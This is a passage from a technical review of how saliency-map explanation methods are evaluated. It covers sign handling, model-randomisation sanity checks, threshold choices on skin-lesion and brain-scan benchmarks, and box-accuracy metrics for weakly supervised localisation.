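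Negative gradients alone did only slightly worse than the unmodified methods on insertion, and at most 11 per cent worse on deletion. Huang and Liu conclude that the magnitude of both positive and negative gradients matters. Absolute values also lowered one measure of error against hand-drawn object outlines on ImageNet-S by 9 per cent, but left another almost unchanged.

Their own metric, ReCover and Predict (RCAP), shows much larger gains, which call for more caution. RCAP multiplies the model's confidence in a partly restored image by the restored pixels' share of the map's total saliency. Taking absolute values doubled the score on ImageNet-S, but keeping only the negative gradients also raised it, by 34 per cent on ImageNet-S and 73 per cent on Places365.

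Some of this may come from normalisation. A map with the values +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1 becomes 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the top pixel then holds 40 per cent of the total. If the researcher first sets the negative value to zero, the top pixel holds all of it. The same pixel still ranks first, but its share of the total, which is a factor in RCAP, rises from 0.4 to 1.

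The ratios are averages over five methods, so they can't show whether the sign rule changed the relative ranking of any two methods. They also cover only images that the models classified with more than 90 per cent confidence.

### Are the signs noise or information?

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for discarding signs. It analyses methods that average gradients over altered copies of an image, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The paper breaks the model's response to each pixel into waves of different frequencies to find which remain after averaging. Signed gradients can cancel, as derivatives of +1 and −1 do when SmoothGrad averages them, but squared gradients can't.

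Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove that the sign of the averaged gradient in Integrated Gradients can change with the path's length. If the sign flips as the path grows, the score must be exactly zero at some length. A negative score therefore need not indicate evidence against the class. The proof uses a single pixel whose effect has a single frequency, so it shows that the sign can flip but not how often this happens in real networks.

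With a single gradient per pixel, squaring and taking absolute values give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when gradients are averaged over noisy copies of the image, because squaring gives more weight to pixels whose gradients fluctuate. Suppose two copies give gradients of 3 and 0 at one pixel, and 2 and 2 at another. The mean absolute values are 1.5 and 2, which puts the second pixel ahead, but the mean squares are 4.5 and 4, which puts the first ahead.

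Mehrpanah and colleagues report that deletion and insertion tests support squared gradients. But for the unsquared methods, they ranked pixels by the negative of the gradient because their formula for the average contains a minus sign. That sign comes from the algebra of the Fourier transform, and the full formula still equals the ordinary average gradient, so the sign gives no clear reason to reverse the ranking. The tests therefore compare squared gradients with signed gradients ranked in reverse, which is weak evidence against signed scores in their usual order.

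Brocki and Chung had reached a more favourable view of signs two years earlier. They suspected that removal tests hide the information in signs because models react badly to masked pixels. They therefore trained models on images with random pixels and small squares set to zero, the same masking that their test uses. Their measure is the area between two curves of the class logit, one from masking the lowest-ranked pixels first and the other from masking the highest-ranked first (a larger area is better). These are the results for ResNet-50 on Food101, a dataset of photographs of dishes:

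| Scores | Ordinary model | Model trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, absolute | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 31.2 | 31.3 |

For Integrated Gradients, absolute scores did better than signed scores on the ordinary model but much worse on the retrained one. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where retraining raised the result for signed scores from 14.0 to 59.6 and for absolute scores from 21.9 to 34.9. Signed SmoothGrad already did better than its absolute version on the ordinary Food101 model, so which scores do better on an ordinary model also depends on the method. Squared SmoothGrad was the best of the unsigned scores on all three datasets, but retraining barely improved its result on Food101.

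The measure favours signed scores. In the six-pixel example, the gap between the two outputs is 11 for the signed ranking and 1.5 for the absolute one. Gradient times input also suits the masking because it estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which is what the test does if the zeros are inserted after rescaling. A different replacement value could shrink the advantage.

The shape of the curves is better evidence that the signs carry information. On the retrained models, the class logit rose as Brocki and Chung masked the pixels with negative scores, and it began to fall once none were left. If the signs were noise, masking those pixels would have had the same effect as masking pixels at random, which produced no such rise. In one photograph of beef tartare, the strongest positive and negative scores lay mostly on the food and alternated from pixel to pixel, a pattern that other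 researchers had attributed to errors in the saliency method.

These findings are compatible with the theory, because a sign that depends on the comparison value can still predict what happens when a test uses that value. It is still unclear how far the result applies to ordinary models. Retraining lowered accuracy on Food101 only from 83.5 to 81.5 per cent, but it may have changed the gradients as well as the response to masking. Scoring the ordinary model's maps on the retrained model would help separate these two effects. If signed scores still did better, the ordinary model's gradients must already have contained the information.

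## The model-randomisation test with and without absolute values

The model-randomisation test alters the model, whereas removal tests alter the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They had noticed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't show what the network learned.

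### How the test works

The main version of the test starts at the output layer and randomises one more layer at each step, until no learned weights remain. After each step, the researcher recomputes the map for the same image and measures its similarity to the original map. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Neither version needs a ground-truth region, and in both a method fails if its map hardly changes.

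One of the similarity measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and no scores are tied among the $n$ pixels, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders. A constructed map of five pixels shows how much depends on the sign rule:

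| Effect of randomisation | Scores | Signed correlation | Absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5, −4, +3, −2, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips every sign | −5, +4, −3, +2, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Scrambles the signs | +5, +4, −3, +2, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses the magnitudes, keeps the signs | +1, −2, +3, −4, +5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Absolute scores hide changes in sign, so a method whose map changes only in sign fails on absolute scores and passes on signed ones. The last row shows that signed scores aren't always more sensitive. A correlation of −1 is also hard to interpret, because it is the lowest possible similarity, yet a map with every sign flipped keeps all of its original structure.

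### Methods whose verdict depends on the sign

Adebayo and colleagues computed the rank correlation both ways. They set no numerical pass mark, so this table treats a map that stays similar as a fail, based on their descriptions of the results:

| Method | Absolute scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass |
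| Gradient times input | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail |

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the signs were kept. On Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. The absolute correlation also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The signed curves of these two methods and the plain gradient coincided on that network, so the plain gradient did clearly better than the other two only when the signs were removed.

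Adebayo and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. If the model's weights are random, its gradient map is white noise. Both methods in effect multiply this map by the input, which gives a noisy copy of the image. The image therefore remains visible in the magnitudes, although the random weights scramble the signs.

### The reply from the inventors of Integrated Gradients

The signed results followed a dispute over an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which claimed that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the finding came from ignoring signs and, for Integrated Gradients, from counting pixels that the method always scores as zero. They are two of the three inventors of Integrated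 Gradients and tested only that method, on MNIST digits.

The pixels that always score zero are the black ones, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Two unrelated maps can therefore score as almost identical, because the black pixels rank below all the others in both. When signs are kept, the zeros rank between the negative and positive scores and no longer raise the correlation.

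Sundararajan and Taly's results on 50 images fit this account. The absolute correlation stayed near 1.0 as they randomised the network. It fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and the signed correlation dropped to 0.0. The 0.4 also has a mechanical cause, because both maps multiply the gradient by the same brightness, so a bright pixel tends to get a larger absolute score than a dim one even when the gradients are random. They simulated this and got 0.424, so Integrated Gradients could hardly have scored lower on absolute values.

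They argue that taking absolute values, not the method itself, makes the pictures look alike. A heatmap of absolute scores shows pixels for and against the answer in the same colour. When they put positive and negative scores in separate channels, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network's weights were randomised. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Scaling each picture to the full brightness range hides another difference. The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and this sum approached zero as the network became random.

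Adebayo and colleagues doubt that this property affects how people perceive the pictures. They argue that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Neither side tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work. The two positions are compatible, because Integrated Gradients can respond to the weights without someone who sees only its absolute heatmap noticing.

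### Noise gets the best possible score

A signed correlation of zero shows that the map changed, but not that either map was any good. A program that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would also get zero. In the calibration figures of Adebayo and colleagues, pairs of random Gaussian maps had an average rank correlation of 0.0002 with signs and 0.0004 without.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a similar result for the structural similarity index (SSIM), another measure used in the test. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch:

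$$\text{SSIM} = M \cdot \frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two patches, $M$ compares their means and equals 1 when they are equal, and $c$ is a small constant. The variance, var, measures how much the scores vary within a patch, and the covariance, cov, is high when the scores of both patches rise and fall together. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so gradient methods have an advantage in the test for a reason unrelated to the model.

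The formula also makes SSIM depend on how the maps are normalised. If $c$ is 0.001, two unrelated patches with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01 have an SSIM of 0.05. If each map has one extreme pixel elsewhere, and dividing by it makes the other scores ten times smaller, the variances fall to 0.0001 and the SSIM rises to 0.83. Rank correlation wouldn't change. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar by SSIM on ImageNet even though Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs for that measure. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its mean squared score, which makes the scale less dependent on a single pixel.

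Binder and colleagues took up the problem because two tests conflicted. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, did badly in the randomisation test. But both clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They admit that the blurring test is also imperfect, but their proof about noise doesn't depend on it.

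### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part that still has its learned weights and $g$ is the random part above it. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must score it near zero both before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, Binder and colleagues found that areas such as a lake's surface and grass stayed irrelevant when they randomised everything above layer 12.

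Strong activations tend to survive for a similar reason. Suppose a neuron with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, receives two inputs, one five times as large as the other. If the larger input contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more 6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the inputs were equal. The regions that dominated the last intact layer will therefore usually dominate the map too, especially when the map shows absolute values, which hide any sign changes caused by the random weights.

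Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented how little the model had changed.

Binder and colleagues accept that a saliency map should depend on the model's weights. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

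### Two revised tests and their rankings

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs to the test in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The results here come from their later paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of its four authors also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

The first repair, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before computing SSIM. This removes some of the noise that had made gradient maps look sensitive. The similarity scores of gradient maps got noticeably worse, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

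Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

The original map is $e$, the map from the random network is $\hat{e}$, $B$ is the number of bins and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. A higher score is better. With four bins, for example, a map with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over the bins, the entropy becomes 1.39 and the score is 0.47.

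Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues had reported. The rankings differed considerably between the original and efficient tests on all four combinations of model and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly below them.

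Efficient MPRT doesn't account for where the scores are, because it uses the entropy of their histogram. Moving every score to a different pixel leaves the entropy unchanged, and so does flipping every sign. All the altered maps in the five-pixel table would score zero, since each still has five well-separated values. The test avoids the choice between signed and absolute correlation, but it can miss changes that either correlation would detect.

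Hedström and colleagues ran the original test from the bottom up as well as from the top down, and found that layer order changed the scores substantially but the ranking of the methods only slightly. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in both directions, but SSIM fell faster from the bottom up. Guided backpropagation had looked almost independent of the weights in the top-down test, but not in the bottom-up one. Both directions end with a fully random network, so the scores can differ only at the intermediate stages.

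Sign handling still varied between methods in these experiments. Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for SmoothGrad and for one version of the plain gradient, kept only positive scores for Grad-CAM, and kept the signs for the other methods. They also compared how reliably the original test, Efficient MPRT and Smooth MPRT responded to small and large disturbances. Efficient MPRT came first in nine of the 16 comparisons and Smooth MPRT in the other seven, but many of the margins were within a standard deviation. They conclude that every method they examined passes the basic test, because every map changed to some degree.

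### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result can also depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit. They therefore trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks.

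In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate guided backpropagation from the plain gradient. They support this with example maps, the kind of visual evidence Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Still, the examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the weights.

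Researchers still use both the original and the revised test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles each layer's weights and reports rank correlations. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates saliency methods on satellite and aerial images, reports the rise in entropy or another complexity measure. Both papers call their measure MPRT, but a value near zero is good in the first and bad in the second, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing the numbers.

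## Skin-lesion images scored at three thresholds

The randomisation test compares whole maps with each other, so it needs no threshold, but benchmarks with a ground-truth region usually do. Ya and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold in their benchmark, but they changed two other steps at the same time. A single-author preprint from 2025 isolates the threshold's effect. It scores seven saliency methods on images of skin lesions. The method that ranked first at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 did not rank first at 0.7.

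The images come from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions with a mask for each lesion. The model was a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, with its last block and classifier retrained to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. The test used 500 images, 167 of them melanomas. The methods were LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, three of its variants (SmoothGrad IG, Blur IG and Guided IG) and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by the Integrated Gradients scores inside them.

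For each map, the author rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, selected the pixels above a threshold and computed their pixel IoU with the lesion mask. There were 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95. These are the results for LIME at three of them:

| Threshold | IoU of LIME | Rank of LIME | Highest-scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1565 | 4 | XRAI |
| 0.5 | 0.1565 | 2 | XRAI |
| 0.7 | 0.1565 | 1 | LIME |

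LIME's IoU was 0.1565 at all three thresholds, but it rose from fourth place at 0.3 to second at 0.5 and first at 0.7 because the scores of the three methods ahead of it fell. XRAI's, for example, dropped from 0.2784 at 0.3 to 0.1483 at 0.7.

XRAI led LIME by 0.12 at a threshold of 0.3, while LIME led by only 0.008 at 0.7. These results are good evidence that XRAI's advantage disappears at high thresholds, but much weaker evidence that LIME is better there.

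### Why high thresholds leave little of a gradient map

The rescaling is min–max normalisation. If $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the normalised score is

$$\tilde{a}_i = \frac{a_i - \min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j}$$

Normalisation scales every pixel relative to the highest one. Suppose a lesion covers 10,000 pixels of a 224×224 image. A gradient map gives 50 of them a score of 10, the other 9,950 a score of 1.2, and the background 0. This map separates the lesion from the background perfectly, but after normalisation most of the lesion has a value of only 0.12. The IoU is 1 at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.15 and above, only the 50 highest-scoring pixels remain, and the IoU falls to 0.005.

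Capping the scores at the 99th percentile before rescaling, as Smilkov and colleagues do for display, changes the result. The cap is 1.2, every lesion pixel gets a value of 1, and the IoU is 1 at all 19 thresholds.

The example fits the paper's finding that gradient-based methods scored steadily lower as the threshold rose. Single extreme pixels should affect XRAI less because it scores whole regions. Its score can still fall because each threshold increase may remove another region that belongs to the lesion.

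### Why LIME's score never changes

A LIME map with graded scores would also change with the threshold. If three super-pixels have normalised weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.3 selects all three, 0.5 selects two and 0.7 selects one. An average over 500 such maps seems unlikely to stay the same to four decimal places.

A map of only zeros and ones would behave this way, because every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same pixels. LIME software can produce such maps. Frank Kramer Lab's *lime pro*, part of a library for medical images, takes a mask of the positive super-pixels from LIME and uses it as the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* lets the user choose between "discretized masks" and LIME's scores. The skin-lesion benchmark therefore probably scored masks, although only its code could confirm this.

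The author instead explains the constant score by LIME's supposed tendency to spread attribution diffusely and evenly, and extends this explanation to perturbation-based methods in general. But LIME was the only such method tested. Occlusion, for example, produces graded maps, and nothing in the results suggests that its score would stay constant.

If LIME's maps were masks, choosing which super-pixels to keep was already a threshold decision. Keeping two instead of five could change the IoU considerably, but this effect would not show up when the later threshold was varied from 0.05 to 0.95. The comparison would then be between six methods at 19 cut-offs and LIME at a single, hidden cut-off.

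### The area under the IoU curve

To avoid choosing one threshold, the author plots IoU against the threshold $\tau$ and measures the area under the curve:

$$\text{area} = \int_{0.05}^{0.95} \text{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

By this measure XRAI came first, 31 per cent ahead of LIME and 204 per cent ahead of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Its lead over each of the other six methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG could not be distinguished from each other, and neither could Blur IG and Guided IG, so the results don't support a strict ranking from one to seven.

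The area is a reasonable summary of how a method does across thresholds. Reporting only the result at 0.7 would put LIME first and leave out XRAI's large lead at lower thresholds. But two of the claims about thresholds need correcting.

The abstract gives relative differences in score when it states that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points. Ranks run from one to seven, so they can't change by percentage points, and IoU lies between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than 100. If a method's IoU rises from 0.05 to 0.15, for instance, it rises by 200 per cent but by only 10 percentage points. Such a rise may or may not change the method's rank. The evidence for a rank reversal is the change of first place between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

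The areas also need correcting for the width of the threshold interval, which is 0.9 rather than 1. A method with a constant IoU of $c$ therefore has an area of $0.9c$. For LIME, $c = 0.1565$ gives an area of 0.141, so the interval's width accounts for all of the reported change of −10 per cent. Dividing each area by 0.9 would give an average IoU and remove the discrepancy. The ranking and XRAI's 31 per cent lead would stay the same, because every area is divided by the same number.

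The area still depends on how the maps are scaled, which is a harder problem. In the example with 50 extreme pixels, the area is about 0.08 without the cap and 0.90 with it, although every lesion pixel scores higher than every background pixel in both cases. Top-M selection would give an IoU of 1 either way.

A smooth rescaling has a similar effect. Let $\varphi$ be an increasing function that leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, such as the square root. Over the full range of thresholds, the area after rescaling is

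$$\int_0^1 \text{IoU}_\varphi(\tau)\,d\tau = \int_0^1 \text{IoU}(s)\,\varphi'(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is a threshold on the original scale. The rescaling therefore decides how much weight each original threshold gets. With the square root, $\varphi'(s) = 1/(2\sqrt{s})$, so a threshold of 0.1 counts three times as much as one of 0.9.

Taking the square root of a saliency map can reverse a ranking, even though it keeps the pixels in the same order. Suppose a gradient method has an IoU of 0.40 at thresholds below 0.25 and 0.05 above. The area under its IoU curve across all thresholds is 0.14, which puts it behind a LIME mask whose IoU is 0.1565 at every threshold. Taking the square root moves the gradient method's drop from 0.25 to 0.5 and raises its area to 0.23, which puts it ahead. The mask's area doesn't change, because the mask contains only 0s and 1s, and the square root leaves both unchanged.

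The range of thresholds is a choice as well. XRAI already scores below LIME at 0.7, so the area under the curve from 0.7 upwards would favour LIME if XRAI's score kept falling. The author's term "threshold-free" hides these choices. Plotting each method's whole curve would show readers where the curves cross.

### Small and large lesions

The author also divided the images by lesion size, with 133 small, 160 medium and 207 large lesions. XRAI had the largest area in all three groups. On small lesions it scored 0.106, more than twice Grad-CAM's 0.046. Grad-CAM's score rose by 269 per cent from small to large lesions, which implies a score of about 0.17 on large ones. Blur IG's score hardly changed.

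Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a plausible cause of its poor result on small lesions, which may fill only a few cells.

However, larger regions also make a high IoU more likely by chance. Suppose a map marks a random fifth of the image, regardless of where the lesion is. If the lesion covers 5 per cent of the image, the expected overlap is 1 per cent and the union is 24 per cent, so the IoU is about 0.04. If the lesion covers 40 per cent, the overlap is 8 per cent and the union is 52 per cent, so the IoU is about 0.15. This improvement of about 0.11 is almost exactly the size of Grad-CAM's.

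Selecting the whole image gives an IoU equal to the fraction of the image that the lesion covers. For any lesion that covers more than 16 per cent of the image, this IoU would exceed LIME's average of 0.1565. Comparing each method with baselines like this one in every size group would show how much of the improvement comes from better maps.

If a method's selection stays small, its IoU can instead fall as lesions grow. A method that marks 2,000 pixels, all inside the lesion, has an IoU of 0.50 for a lesion of 4,000 pixels and 0.10 for one of 20,000. Blur IG's flat result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lesion size has no effect on it. More of its selection could fall inside large lesions while covering a smaller share of them, and the two effects could cancel out.

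### Brain scans with stable rankings

The skin-lesion result comes from one dataset and one model, a limitation the author acknowledges. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared saliency methods in a much larger experiment, on about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank. It reports that, unlike in the skin-lesion experiment, the ranking of methods stayed consistent when the threshold changed.

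Siegel and colleagues trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after removing the variation that each measurement shared with the rest of the brain. The region then served as the ground truth. Before scoring a map, they took its absolute values, smoothed it with a 4 mm filter, scaled it by its 99th percentile and removed everything below a percentile threshold. The main score was the share of the remaining attribution that lay inside the region.

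They tried five thresholds for brain scans, from no cut-off to the 99th percentile, and five for ImageNet photographs, from no cut-off to the 95th. They kept the 99th percentile for the scans and the 95th for the photographs because these gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. As a check, they rescored every method on every task at the threshold that suited it best. The scores hardly changed and the rankings remained consistent.

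This check is weaker than it sounds, because if the chosen threshold was already the best in nearly all cases, most of the "best" scores were the same as before. It does show that the chosen threshold didn't put any method at a serious disadvantage, but not that the ranking would be the same at, say, the 80th percentile. Testing that would be the counterpart of comparing 0.3 with 0.7 on skin lesions.

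The protocol may also make the rankings more stable, because a percentile threshold, unlike a fixed one, normally keeps the same share of every map. At the 95th percentile, about 2,500 pixels of a 224×224 map remain, whether the map has a few extreme values or none.

Smoothing removes many of the extreme values. On a grid of 1 mm voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), a 4 mm Gaussian filter reduces an isolated voxel to about 1/77 of its original value, while the middle of a wide, even patch is unchanged. Smoothing helps gradient maps most because they tend to have scattered peaks.

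The two scores also differ for small selections. If the selected voxels make up 1 per cent of the scan and all lie inside a region that covers 5 per cent, the brain-scan score is 1, because all the remaining attribution falls there. The IoU is only 0.20, because the selection covers a fifth of the region. This may explain why the highest thresholds worked best on brain scans, while gradient-based methods did best at low thresholds on skin lesions.

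Whether a change of threshold alters the ranking also depends on which methods are compared. Siegel and colleagues didn't test LIME or XRAI, so their comparison included no two-valued mask whose score stayed the same while the other methods' scores fell. The gaps between their methods were also wide. SmoothGrad ranked the correct region among the top three in at least 99 per cent of cases for each of eight measurements, while standard Grad-CAM did so in 0 to 84 per cent. A change of threshold is less likely to reverse gaps this wide than the 0.008 gap between LIME and XRAI.

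The ground truth on brain scans is better supported. Siegel and colleagues retrained networks on scans with the target region blanked out. The share of variance the network could predict in the brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, fell from 74 per cent to zero. The brain stem was the main exception, with 31 per cent still predictable.

A lesion mask shows where the lesion is, but not whether the classifier relied on it. The skin-lesion network was 92.6 per cent accurate on the validation images, where about 11 per cent of lesions were melanomas, so always answering "not melanoma" would have been right about 89 per cent of the time. The network was trained with extra weight on melanomas, which can lower overall accuracy, so this figure doesn't show that it failed to learn. But if the network relied partly on the surrounding skin, even a perfect saliency map would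 have a low IoU, and small differences in protocol could then determine how the methods rank.

### A change of sign rule between brains and photographs

The protocol's handling of signs may also have affected the results of the brain-scan study. When Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet, using 7,769 object masks as ground truth, the leading methods ranked in roughly the reverse order. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which had done badly on brain scans, did well on photographs, and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and LRP suit photographs and need adapting for brain scans.

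The scans were scored using absolute values, but for the photographs the colour channels were summed and negative scores discarded. Discarding negative scores doesn't affect Grad-CAM, whose final ReLU has already removed them, and it probably has little effect on LRP rules that downweight or discard negative contributions. SmoothGrad, however, loses every pixel whose darkness supports the answer. In BackX, gradient-based methods did better with absolute values, so the different sign rule may have contributed to SmoothGrad's lower rank on photographs. Rescoring the photographs with absolute values would show how much it contributed.

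The sign rule made little difference in another experiment by Siegel and colleagues. They compared maps from a network that predicts age from brain scans, using 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy controls. LRP indicated that the fluid-filled ventricles mattered more for the patients than for the controls, while SmoothGrad indicated that they mattered less. The comparison used only positive scores, but absolute values gave similar patterns.

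## Tuned thresholds and box accuracy in weakly supervised localisation

The skin-lesion preprint averaged over thresholds to avoid choosing one. Five years earlier, researchers who use saliency maps to find objects had dealt with the same problem by giving each method its best threshold. In their task, weakly supervised object localisation, a model learns only from image labels, such as "duck", and must then draw a box round the duck. This is attractive because labelling an image takes much less work than drawing a box on it.

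Most methods for the task build on class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM needs a network that averages its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to one linear layer. If $g_d(i,j)$ is the activation of feature map $d$ at position $(i,j)$, and $W_{cd}$ is the linear layer's weight from that feature map to class $c$, the saliency map is

$$f_c(i,j) = \sum_d W_{cd}\, g_d(i,j)$$

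The average of this map over all positions is the class score. To get a box, researchers normalised the map, kept the values above a fixed threshold, usually 0.2, and drew a rectangle round the largest connected region.

The boxes were often too small, because a classifier can recognise a duck by its face alone. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions during training. SPG trains on masks made from the network's own activations, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. The best published accuracy rose from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet.

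### How a fixed threshold can create an improvement

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that much of this progress was illusory. They say the newer methods changed the distribution of scores in the maps, which affects results at a fixed threshold even if the maps separate object from background no better.

Suppose a duck has a bounding box of 10,000 pixels and its head has one of 1,600. CAM scores the head at 1, the body at 0.15 and the background at 0.05. A newer method scores them at 1, 0.5 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.2, CAM's box contains only the head and has an IoU of 0.16, while the newer method's box fits the duck exactly. At a threshold of 0.1, both boxes fit the duck exactly.

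The threshold wasn't always 0.2 either. CutMix used 0.15, SPG searched a grid of values, and HaS chose a value after looking at a few example images. Normalisation varied too. The CutMix paper describes dividing the map by its maximum, but the code applies min–max normalisation. For a map with scores from 2 to 10, a threshold of 0.15 selects the whole image under the first rule, because every score is above 1.5, but only scores above 3.2 under the second.

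The usual measure, top-1 localisation, counted an image as correct only if the model both named the right class and placed the box correctly, so a better classifier could raise the score without improving any box. Choe and colleagues remove this effect by always using the map for the true class.

### The BoxAcc measures and PxAP

For a map $s_n$ of image $n$, let $\text{box}(s_n, \tau)$ be the rectangle round the largest connected part at or above the threshold $\tau$, and let $B_n$ be the true box. Box accuracy is the share of the $N$ images in which the IoU of the two boxes reaches a pass mark $\delta$:

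$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}(s_n, \tau),\, B_n) \ge \delta\big], \qquad \text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_\tau\, \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, 0.5)$$

MaxBoxAcc scores each method at its best threshold, using the same threshold for every test image. Taking the square root of every normalised map would change the best threshold but not the maximum accuracy. The same transformation can change the area under the IoU curve, which the skin-lesion benchmark uses.

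Soon afterwards, Choe and colleagues replaced MaxBoxAcc with MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the results for three pass marks:

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.7\}} \max_\tau\, \text{BoxAccV2}(\tau, \delta)$$

BoxAccV2 draws a box round every connected part of the map, not only the largest, and scores the one that best matches a true box. This helps when the object is small, but it does not penalise extra boxes. A fixed map of separate concentric rings would produce centred boxes of many sizes for every image, and only the best match would count.

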